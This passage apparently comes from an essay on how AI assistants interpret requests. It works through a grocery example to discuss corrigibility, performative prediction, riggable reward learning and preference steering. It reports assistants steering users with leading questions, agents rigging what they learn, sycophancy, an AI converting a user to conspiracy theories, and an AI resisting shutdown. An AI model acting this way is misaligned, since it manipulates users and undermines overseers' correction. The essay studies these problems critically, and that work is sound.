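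Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave people with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side. The other, which can be called the mixed shape, needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the mixed shape can put their block in either place, so a literal robot assumes they choose each half the time. If the robot gives the side shape a probability b beforehand, then after seeing a block at the side it gives it

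b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.25, this is only 0.4. The robot still rates the mixed shape as more likely and puts its own block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have completed the mixed shape too. So a person who wants the side shape can't get it, whichever placement they choose.

A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted the mixed shape would have put their block on top, because the literal robot can interpret that placement in only one way. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the side shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own signal and sending a signal does not reduce the reward.

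The pragmatic robot instead makes mistakes when people aren't signalling. Suppose a quarter of people want the side shape. If nobody signals, the pragmatic robot builds the right shape for all of that quarter but only half of the others, which is 62.5% of people overall, while the literal robot gets 75% right. If everyone signals, the pragmatic robot gets 100% right and the literal robot still gets 75%. The pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice when more than a third of people signal.

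The apples example doesn't meet Lazarski and Fisac's condition, because naming a shop loses a point. If users start out never naming a shop, the assistant does best by choosing the corner shop. Users then adapt to that choice, and the pair settles on the worse of the two conventions, which scores 9.375. Without the penalty for naming a shop, both conventions would score 10. The concern about correction is also weaker for an assistant that takes instructions in words, since a user can always type "no, the supermarket".

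### When the forecast shapes the intention

In all these cases, the user knows which shop they want, and only their wording depends on the assistant. But what the user wants can also depend on what they expect the assistant to do. Suppose a user expects the assistant to order from the supermarket, with delivery at six. They invite a friend over, plan a pie that needs the cooking apples only the supermarket sells, and then type "get me some apples". They mean a supermarket order. If they had expected the assistant to go to the corner shop, they would have planned an afternoon snack instead, and the same words would have meant apples from the corner shop.

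Philosophers reached a related point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice held that what a speaker means on a particular occasion depends entirely on what the speaker intends. This might seem to let people mean anything they like, as Humpty Dumpty does in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* when he says "glory" and then tells Alice he meant "a nice knock-down argument". In 1968 Alfred MacKay accused another philosopher, Keith Donnellan, of holding a theory of reference that would allow speakers to do this.

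Donnellan replied that intentions depend on expectations. Humpty Dumpty had no reason to think that Alice would understand him, so he could not have intended her to. Donnellan added that if he ended his own reply with "there's glory for you", his readers would know what he meant, since they had just read about Humpty Dumpty. He could use "glory" in a new sense because he could expect them to understand it.

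The Open University's *The Humpty objection* defends Grice in the same way, by separating intending from wanting. Most people would like to deposit $8 million of government bonds in their bank vault, but hardly anyone can intend to, because they don't expect to succeed. Similarly, a user who knows that the assistant never uses the robot for picking might want apples from the garden, but they can hardly mean "pick some" by "get me some apples". An assistant that is known never to pick apples would therefore be right to conclude that nobody is asking it to.

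The more confidence an intention requires, the more a user's intent depends on what they expect the assistant to do. Devitt (2020) collects several versions of this confidence requirement in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*. In a 1971 paper, Grice held that someone who intends to do a thing "is sure that he will in fact do" it. Elsewhere he required only that a speaker think there is some chance of success. Devitt rejects the idea that expectations constrain intentions in this way.

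Suppose the user thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant will go to the supermarket. On the strict version, they can't intend the apples to come from a particular shop, only that apples arrive. On the weaker version, they can intend either shop. The weaker version fits errands better, because people often send requests to unreliable friends and can mean a particular shop without being sure that the friend will go there. If that is right, an assistant's policy rules out only the readings that users think the assistant would never adopt. Most of the policy's influence on what people intend comes from ordinary planning, as with the pie.

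### Policies that fulfil the intentions they create

Let π be the assistant's policy, and let I(π) be the intent a user forms when they predict that the assistant will follow π. The policy is consistent if it fulfils I(π).

Ordinary interpretation is the case where I(π) is the same for every policy π. For example, suppose a user needs the supermarket's cooking apples, regardless of what the assistant usually does. The user has one intent, and only a policy that delivers those apples is consistent. The assistant can treat that intent as something to discover.

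The user who plans around the forecast is different:

- If they predict the supermarket, they plan a pie and intend the supermarket.
- If they predict the corner shop, they plan a snack and intend the corner shop.

Both policies are consistent, so the rule "do what I say" doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow. Each reading matches the user's intent only because the user predicted that the assistant would adopt it. If a tester asked "is this what you meant?" after every errand, the user would say "yes" every time under either policy, even if they enjoy the pie evenings far more than the snacks.

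This is often harmless. A user can plan around either shop if it is reliable, and may care little which one it is. It becomes a problem when one policy would be better for the user, because a perfect record of fulfilled requests won't show that. Finding out would require knowing what the user would have planned under the other policy.

The user's intent depends on the policy they expect the assistant to follow, which may not be the one it has. If an unannounced update makes the assistant go to the corner shop instead of the supermarket, a user who still expects the supermarket has planned the pie, and the assistant gets the request wrong by going to the corner shop. To interpret the request correctly, the assistant has to know what the user expects of it, for example from the errands it has already run for them.

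For some users, no fixed policy gives them what they want once they expect it. Suppose a user wants the apples to come from whichever shop they don't predict. If they predict the supermarket, they want the corner shop, and vice versa. Asking doesn't help, because a user who answers "the corner shop" now expects it. The same pattern can arise even if nobody wants a surprise, when a popular assistant sends everyone's order to one shop and the queue there makes everyone prefer the other.

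The assistant can get round this by choosing at random. Let p be the chance that it goes to the supermarket. The user guesses the more likely shop and is pleased when the guess is wrong, so the chance of pleasing the user is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0.5. The user then has no reason to prefer either guess, and the assistant has no reason to favour either shop, so the even mixture is consistent, meaning that neither side can improve on it. But it pleases the user only half the time. Adding options would help more than finding a cleverer way to choose between two. With ten equally likely shops, the user would guess wrong nine times in ten.

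On Grice's strict version, the user who wants a surprise doesn't intend one, because someone who is sure that the apples will come from the supermarket can wish for them to come from the corner shop but can't intend it. That may be the right description, but supermarket apples will disappoint the user just as much whether we call this a wish or an intention.

### Why retraining can settle on the wrong policy

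A developer might try to find a good policy by repeatedly deploying an assistant, recording what users turned out to mean, and retraining it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this process for any predictive model that affects what it predicts. In its example, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

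Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once people have reacted to that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model:

- A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces itself, so retraining leaves it unchanged: θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S).
- An optimal model has the lowest loss once the data have shifted in response: θ_O = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

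The stable case holds the data fixed while θ varies, whereas the optimal case lets the data change with θ. Each apple convention is stable, but only the supermarket convention is optimal. A developer who starts with new users, who name no shop, will choose the corner shop. Once users have adapted to that choice, everyone in the records who sends the bare request wants the corner shop. Retraining on those records therefore keeps the same policy, and the developer never discovers the extra 0.25 available from the supermarket convention.

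Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum. If two models start a certain distance apart, one round of retraining multiplies that distance by at most εβ/γ. When this is below 1, the distance keeps shrinking, so retraining converges to the same model from every starting point. The apples example can't satisfy this condition, because it has two stable policies. Its users react too abruptly. When the chance that a bare request goes to the supermarket rises from 49% to 51%, all the supermarket users stop naming their shop at once.

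Without such a condition, there may be no stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least a half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, much as an assistant would if it kept learning from the user who wants a surprise. The optimal prediction is a half, which gives the smallest error, but retraining would immediately move away from it.

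Convergence is no guarantee of quality either. Perdomo and colleagues show that under some further conditions, stable and optimal models lie within a fixed distance of each other. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that this distance can be too large to be of any use, and that the only stable model can be the worst one available. With convenient numbers, their example works as follows:

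1. The model has one setting, θ, and the data respond by moving to z = 0.75θ.
2. The loss is −θz + θ²/2, so for given data the best setting is θ = z.
3. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies θ by 0.75, and it converges to 0.
4. Once the data have responded, the actual loss is −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0.

When θ starts at 1, the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 after one round and then approaches 0, so every round makes the model worse even though it finds the best setting for the latest data. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears their own ideas repeated and cannot tell whether they are reasonable outside it.

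Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining with data from earlier rounds can reach a stable model in a wider range of problems. But faster convergence doesn't help if the stable model is the wrong one. Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data respond to the model and using that estimate to choose the model. In the apples example, a developer could ask a sample of users how they would word the request under each policy. Their answers would show that the supermarket convention is better before any users had to go through a switch.

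The comparison with users is limited because Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model produces the same data no matter when it is deployed. Users remember how the assistant behaved last month, which is why an unannounced change does so much harm until they adjust.

Choosing a policy based on the response it will produce also works differently when that response is a change in what people want. A simplified version of another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows why. A forecaster announces that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 + θ, and the announcement changes the real chance to 0.7 + 0.1θ. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, which matches the real chance. The optimal forecast is 75%, which makes the real chance 72.5%. This forecast is slightly wrong, but its average loss is lower because it makes the coin more predictable.

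An assistant scored on how often it fulfils requests could raise its score in the same way, by getting users to expect, and so plan around, whatever is easiest for it to deliver. *Agency engineering*, an essay on aligning AI with human intent, argues more generally that people's intentions come largely from their surroundings, so an AI that changes those surroundings will change what people intend, even while it faithfully carries out their wishes. The essay is mostly about whole cultures and offers no measurements, but the coin example shows that the incentive can arise just from trying to predict well.

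## Respecting intent without steering it

An assistant can shift what users want within a single errand, just by how it words a question. Suppose it is February, so the apples must come from one of the two shops. The assistant completes 95% of orders from the corner shop but only 80% of those from the supermarket, which often runs out. If it asks "Corner shop or supermarket?", 37.5% of users choose the corner shop. If it asks "Corner shop, as usual?", 80% do. The share of users who get what they chose is then:

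- Neutral question: 0.375 × 0.95 + 0.625 × 0.80 = 85.6%
- Leading question: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 92%

A developer who trains the assistant to raise this share will teach it to ask the leading question without making it any better at shopping.

The leading question may leave users worse off even though it raises the fulfilment rate. Suppose a failed order scores 0 and the other scores are the same as before. Someone who wanted the supermarket has an expected score of 0.80 × 10 = 8 from an order there and 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 from the corner shop. The leading question moves 42.5% of users from the supermarket to the corner shop, so the average score, judged by what users would have chosen after the neutral question, falls from 8.56 to 8.39.

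The corner shop's reliability is still a good reason for some people to use it. A supermarket user who would rate the corner shop's apples at 8.5 instead of 8 would do slightly better there, and the assistant can help by mentioning that the supermarket runs out one time in five. This might also raise the fulfilment rate, but it gives users a fact they can weigh for themselves. "As usual" is false for anyone who normally orders from the supermarket. A rule against false statements would exclude that phrase but still allow "Shall I go to the corner shop?", which could have much the same effect.

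The 80% is made up, but wording does affect answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form their preferences when they are asked for them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Their preferences can also depend on whether they are choosing between options, rating them or pricing them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference also influences it. Making a choice can change preferences too, mostly when they were already weak or uncertain. This suggests that a leading question would most affect users who had no view on the point, like the new homeowner who has never thought about picking or buying. Most of this research is about surveys and ordinary choices, not AI assistants.

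The incentive to steer preferences extends beyond questions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reviews work on recommender systems, which can gain by shifting people's preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system shapes a user's wishes to suit its own objectives and then appears to serve them.

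### Learning that the assistant cannot rig

The assistant gains from asking the leading question because its conduct affects what it learns about the user. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study this problem in agents that learn what to aim for while acting on it. The aim is a reward function, R, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. They define two properties that a good learning process should have.

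A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it will end up with:

Σ P(h | π) × e(h) is the same for every policy π

Here h is a full history of what the agent did and observed, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions that are possible under the process after h. The apples example fails this test, because the chance of learning "corner shop" is 37.5% with one question and 80% with the other.

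A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not alter. If μ stands for a way the world might be, then:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's actions affect how much it finds out about μ, but have no effect on which R goes with each μ.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both properties with a child who asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. A child who aims to be a banker gets 10 points for banking, while a child who aims to be a doctor gets only 1 for medicine.

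- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Either parent will reveal the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say, the process is unriggable, because the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either. But it is influenceable. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can pick a career by picking a parent.

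An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. The converse is true in a limited sense. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of possible worlds, that gives the same average reward function and therefore the same best behaviour.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that its reward is for white winning is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

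A riggable process can also lead an agent to give up points for an answer it already knows. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, the child in the third case will still ask her, since 10 − 1 = 9 points is better than the 1 point available from medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept a result that is worse according to every one of them.

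They found similar behaviour when they trained simple agents in a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When an agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them, because it could treat banking as half right as long as it hadn't asked. It took the money and credited itself with 4.9. By the doctor's reward function, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9. An assistant that expects to hear "the supermarket" has a similar reason not to ask.

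Their remedy is to tie the aim to something the agent can't influence. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change that aim. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. It loses that influence if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write a note, but that wouldn't change what the envelope would have contained without the agent.

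### Choosing the baseline

For the apples, there are at least three things the envelope could contain.

The envelope could hold what the user wanted before contacting the assistant. This works for someone who always orders from the supermarket. But the new homeowner's envelope would be empty, and anyone else's would leave out what they had learned since, such as that the supermarket is shut.

An assistant could use as its baseline what the user would have wanted if the assistant did not exist. But without the assistant, the user might have had to walk, and might have chosen the corner shop because it was closer, which doesn't help much in deciding where a delivery should come from. This baseline also gets harder to estimate the longer someone has relied on an assistant.

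Or it could hold what the user would have answered if asked a neutral question about this errand. This seems the best of the three, because it changes only one thing about the situation and the assistant can usually learn the answer by asking. A developer could fix the question's wording in advance and list the shops in random order, so that the assistant controls neither. Someone still has to decide which wording is neutral, and that person should not gain from a higher fulfilment rate.

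Even with the question fixed, the assistant can steer users in other ways, such as by doing part of its job worse. Suppose it lets its success rate at the supermarket slip from 80% to 60%, and users respond by switching shops. Its overall success rate will rise if more than about 73% of them end up at the corner shop.

A developer can remove both incentives by weighting the success rate at each shop by its baseline share from the neutral question, 37.5% or 62.5%, regardless of where users actually go. This replaces a score that counts all fulfilled requests together. The leading question then leaves the score at 85.6%, and neglecting the supermarket lowers it to 73.1%. However, the weights will become outdated if users change their habits for reasons of their own. The leading question might also leave only the simplest orders at the supermarket, which would raise the success rate there. The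 new score also doesn't penalize the assistant for steering, although it removes the incentive to do so.

### When preferences really change

Baselines are hardest to apply when a user has changed their mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which of her instructions to follow. If its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, it may also have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits.

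Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a set of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. By their definition, an AI influences someone if that person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

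The table also applies each notion to the apples. In this example, the user originally wants the supermarket, and only the leading question changes that, creating a new preference for the corner shop. The neutral question leads to a supermarket order, worth 8 by the original preference and 4.8 by the new one. The leading question leads to a corner-shop order, worth 7.6 by the original preference and 9.5 by the new one.

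| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Question it favours | Weakness that Carroll and colleagues find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Leading | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Leading | Ignores earlier objections altogether |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Neutral | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Neutral | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
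| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not influence them | Neutral | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the current step | Neither, if buying is a later step | Some influence pays off in one step, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to justify the choice, and the AI may still influence people away from it |
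| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Either, if doing nothing means no apples | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

Real-time reward can give an AI a reason to change what people want, even though it sounds reasonable to require only that they be satisfied at each moment. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them but would want more once he believed them. The first exposure scores -100 by his judgement at the time, and each later one scores +100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

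Judging by the person's initial preferences can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial preference will make him a poet and keep encouraging him, however miserable he becomes.

Final reward resembles the common way of training language models, in which people rate a response after reading it. The researchers suggest that this may help explain sycophancy, in which a model flatters people or hides information to win their approval.

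Planning over a shorter period can remove some of these incentives. Suppose an assistant loses 10 points by turning a supermarket user into a corner-shop user, then scores 9.5 instead of 8 on each later errand. It recovers the loss by the seventh errand, so an assistant that plans only five errands ahead has no incentive to change the user. But clickbait is rewarded on the first click and loses trust later, so a system that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait that one planning over a shorter period would use.

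The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if the user would judge it at least as good as the AI doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. From those policies, it picks one that no other permitted policy improves on for one state of mind without being worse for another. In the apple example, the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means the user gets no apples, both questions pass. If it means asking the neutral question, the leading one fails because it scores 0.4 points lower under the original preference. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone.

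Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious, and that there may be no general solution. Their examples are tiny and made up, but they are enough to show that no notion on the list works everywhere. Some may still work well for particular jobs. Going by the initial preference seems fine for a grocery order that takes an hour, but much less suitable for an assistant that someone keeps for twenty years. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

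### A formula for corrigibility

Max Harms, who wrote the stories about Cora, tried in 2024 to express corrigibility as a formula. It had to deal with an assistant whose actions can change the user's values, and he did this by multiplying two quantities:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment is how much the assistant adds to the user's power compared with doing nothing. Power here means that the user's choices bring about what the user values. If servants always read a queen's face and bring her favourite dish, whatever she orders, she has no power on this measure because her orders make no difference.

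Similarity compares two sets of values: those people are likely to hold if the assistant acts, and those they would hold if it did nothing. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Without this factor, the assistant could raise its score by reshaping the user's values. Suppose the neutral question shows what users would want if the assistant did nothing, and the leading question moves the corner shop's share from 37.5% to 80%. Similarity is then 0.69 on one measure Harms suggested, so the leading question would have to raise empowerment by about 46% to be worth asking.

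The penalty would be just as large if the users' values had changed because the assistant told them something true. Harms recognised this from the start, noting that even a chat about the history of philosophy could count against the assistant. He also accepted that the formula would stop the assistant from protecting users against manipulation by others, since their values would then differ from what they would have been without it. If people would have replaced an idle assistant with a manipulative AI that changed their values, the formula would even reward the first assistant for making the same changes.

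When a critic asked what doing nothing meant, Harms suggested a much briefer comparison, with a world in which the assistant happens to freeze for a minute. A user's values hardly change in a minute, so the assistant could help protect them. But a slow campaign of leading questions might go undetected, because no single minute would make much difference.

In November 2025, Harms reported a worse fault in the definition of power. In a simplified version, let f(w, r) be what the assistant delivers when the user really prefers w and requests r. Draw v and w separately from the preferences a user might have. Power is then the average of

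v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w))

The first part measures how well the result suits a preference v when the request expresses v. The second measures how well the result suits v when the request expresses some other preference, and was meant to set a zero point.

Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer either of two shops. Apples from the preferred shop score 10, apples from the other score 5, and no apples score 0. An obedient assistant, which always goes to the requested shop, gets 10 for the first part and an average of 7.5 for the second, so its score is 2.5. A second assistant can also tell what the user really prefers. It brings nothing if the request matches the preference and follows the request if they differ. It averages 5 for the first part and 0 for the second, so its score is 5. The formula ranks the second assistant higher, although real users nearly always request what they prefer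 and would therefore get no apples from it.

Harms considered removing the second part, which would put the obedient assistant ahead by 10 to 5 in this example. He expected other problems, such as an assistant that gathers power while it waits for an unclear order to become clear, and decided to keep the formula only as a warning. He still believes developers should aim for corrigibility. Repairing the definition of power would also leave the similarity factor unchanged, and that factor can't distinguish persuasion from information.

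Harms and Seth Herd discussed a case that no formula has settled. On Monday a man wishes he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to alter his mind. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow the man's instructions and not act on that wish. He worried that an AI built to do what its user wants might alter the man's mind. Herd replied that the man both wants the change and doesn't want it, so the AI should ask him to clarify.

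### Predicting the answer instead of asking

If an assistant silently predicts what a user would say instead of asking, the question it imagines can still steer the answer. An assistant that imagines asking "Corner shop, as usual?" will predict a "yes" from 80% of users, and can act on that prediction even though they never hear the question.

In 2015, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a more ambitious form of this shortcut. They started with a "genie", an AI that carries out orders safely because it keeps consulting a person. Christiano proposed turning it into a "pseudo-genie", which acts on its predictions of the person's replies. He made two claims, which Yudkowsky (2015) quotes in his response. The weaker claim was that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed too. The stronger claim was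 that, with a sensible person, a catastrophic failure would require a prediction that was obviously and badly wrong.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weaker claim but saw several ways it could fail. In one, the AI simulates a person's answers to 99 questions and asks only the hundredth. The person has learned nothing from the first 99, so they may answer differently than if they had answered and remembered them. In the apples example, a user who is asked three questions about shops might say "just use the supermarket from now on". If the AI predicted those answers instead, the user wouldn't know there was anything to decide.

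His objection to the stronger claim uses ten barrels that the person can see into and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red", which is reasonable given its evidence but plainly wrong to anyone who looks inside. The cases where people most need to be consulted may be like the tenth barrel.

Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagines something important that a person would say at least once in a hundred rounds. In any one round, they most likely won't say it, so an AI that always picks the user's most likely reply will never predict it. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of objecting to each grocery order, perhaps because a guest has an allergy. Over 100 orders, the real user has a 63% chance of objecting at least once, but the predicted user never would. Choosing replies at random according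 to their probabilities would produce about the right number of objections, but probably to the wrong orders.

Christiano claimed only that if an AI works well with people closely involved, good enough predictions could let it work with little involvement. Yudkowsky largely agreed, provided that "good enough" meant accurate and not just reasonable given past data. He doubted that the AI systems worth building would be that accurate at the moments that matter most. A wrong prediction about apples does little harm, and the assistant can use predicted answers as evidence, but it shouldn't treat them as permission for anything it would otherwise have to ask about.

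The same issue arises with instructions that nobody has given yet. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argues that developers can build AI systems that follow both the words and the intent of their instructions. In the discussion below the essay, he adds that he does not mean models that obey hypothetical future instructions. This is a useful limit. An assistant may predict what the user would say about shops to understand a request for apples that the user did make, but it shouldn't order flour just because it predicts that the user will decide to bake tomorrow.

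Herd objected that an AI bound only by present instructions would have a reason to block new ones and to resist being stopped halfway. Barak doubted that an assistant with common sense would treat an order for coffee as a reason to do either. Herd answered that a very capable AI would understand common sense but wouldn't necessarily act on it. Herd's standing orders on shutdown and new instructions fit within Barak's limit because someone has actually given them.

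### Published conventions

For everyday requests, the most practical safeguard is probably a short set of published conventions that stay the same until someone announces a change. For the apples, they might be:

- A request that names no shop means the supermarket.
- If the assistant asks, it names every shop it is considering, in random order.
- It gives the failure rate for each shop when the difference is large.
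- The user can change any of this in ordinary words, and can see the current settings at any time.
- The developer announces changes before they take effect.

The developer settles these points in advance, so the assistant can't tailor its question to what a particular user is likely to agree to. Users know what they will get from a request without details and can ask for something else. Announcing changes also avoids confusing users.

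If users can state their settings, for example by typing "never the corner shop", they don't have to train the assistant through their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses that kind of training in people who use an algorithm that learns from how long they engage with things. To steer it towards their long-term interests, they have to give up some immediate enjoyment and plan far enough ahead for the sacrifice to be worthwhile.

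The conventions would still influence what people want, as with the user who plans a pie or a snack depending on the shop. Publishing the rule lets users see this influence but doesn't show which plans they would prefer. Many users will never look at the settings, so the defaults will decide most cases. *Agency engineering* raises the related difficulty that people may be unable to tell whether they accept an AI's solution because it is good or because the AI had changed their values.

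Letting users change the settings also gives the assistant another way to steer them. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. An assistant that can't ask a leading question about today's apples might instead persuade the user to make the corner shop the permanent default. A developer could require the assistant to give its reasons and the failure rates whenever it suggests a change, and could leave such changes out of its score. Locking the settings would remove this risk completely, but would also stop users from correcting a bad default.

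Finally, the developer may have interests of its own. If the corner shop pays it a commission, the developer could publish a convention that sends every bare request there, and the assistant would follow it openly and consistently. Users could see the convention, but they would need to know about the commission to understand why it was there.
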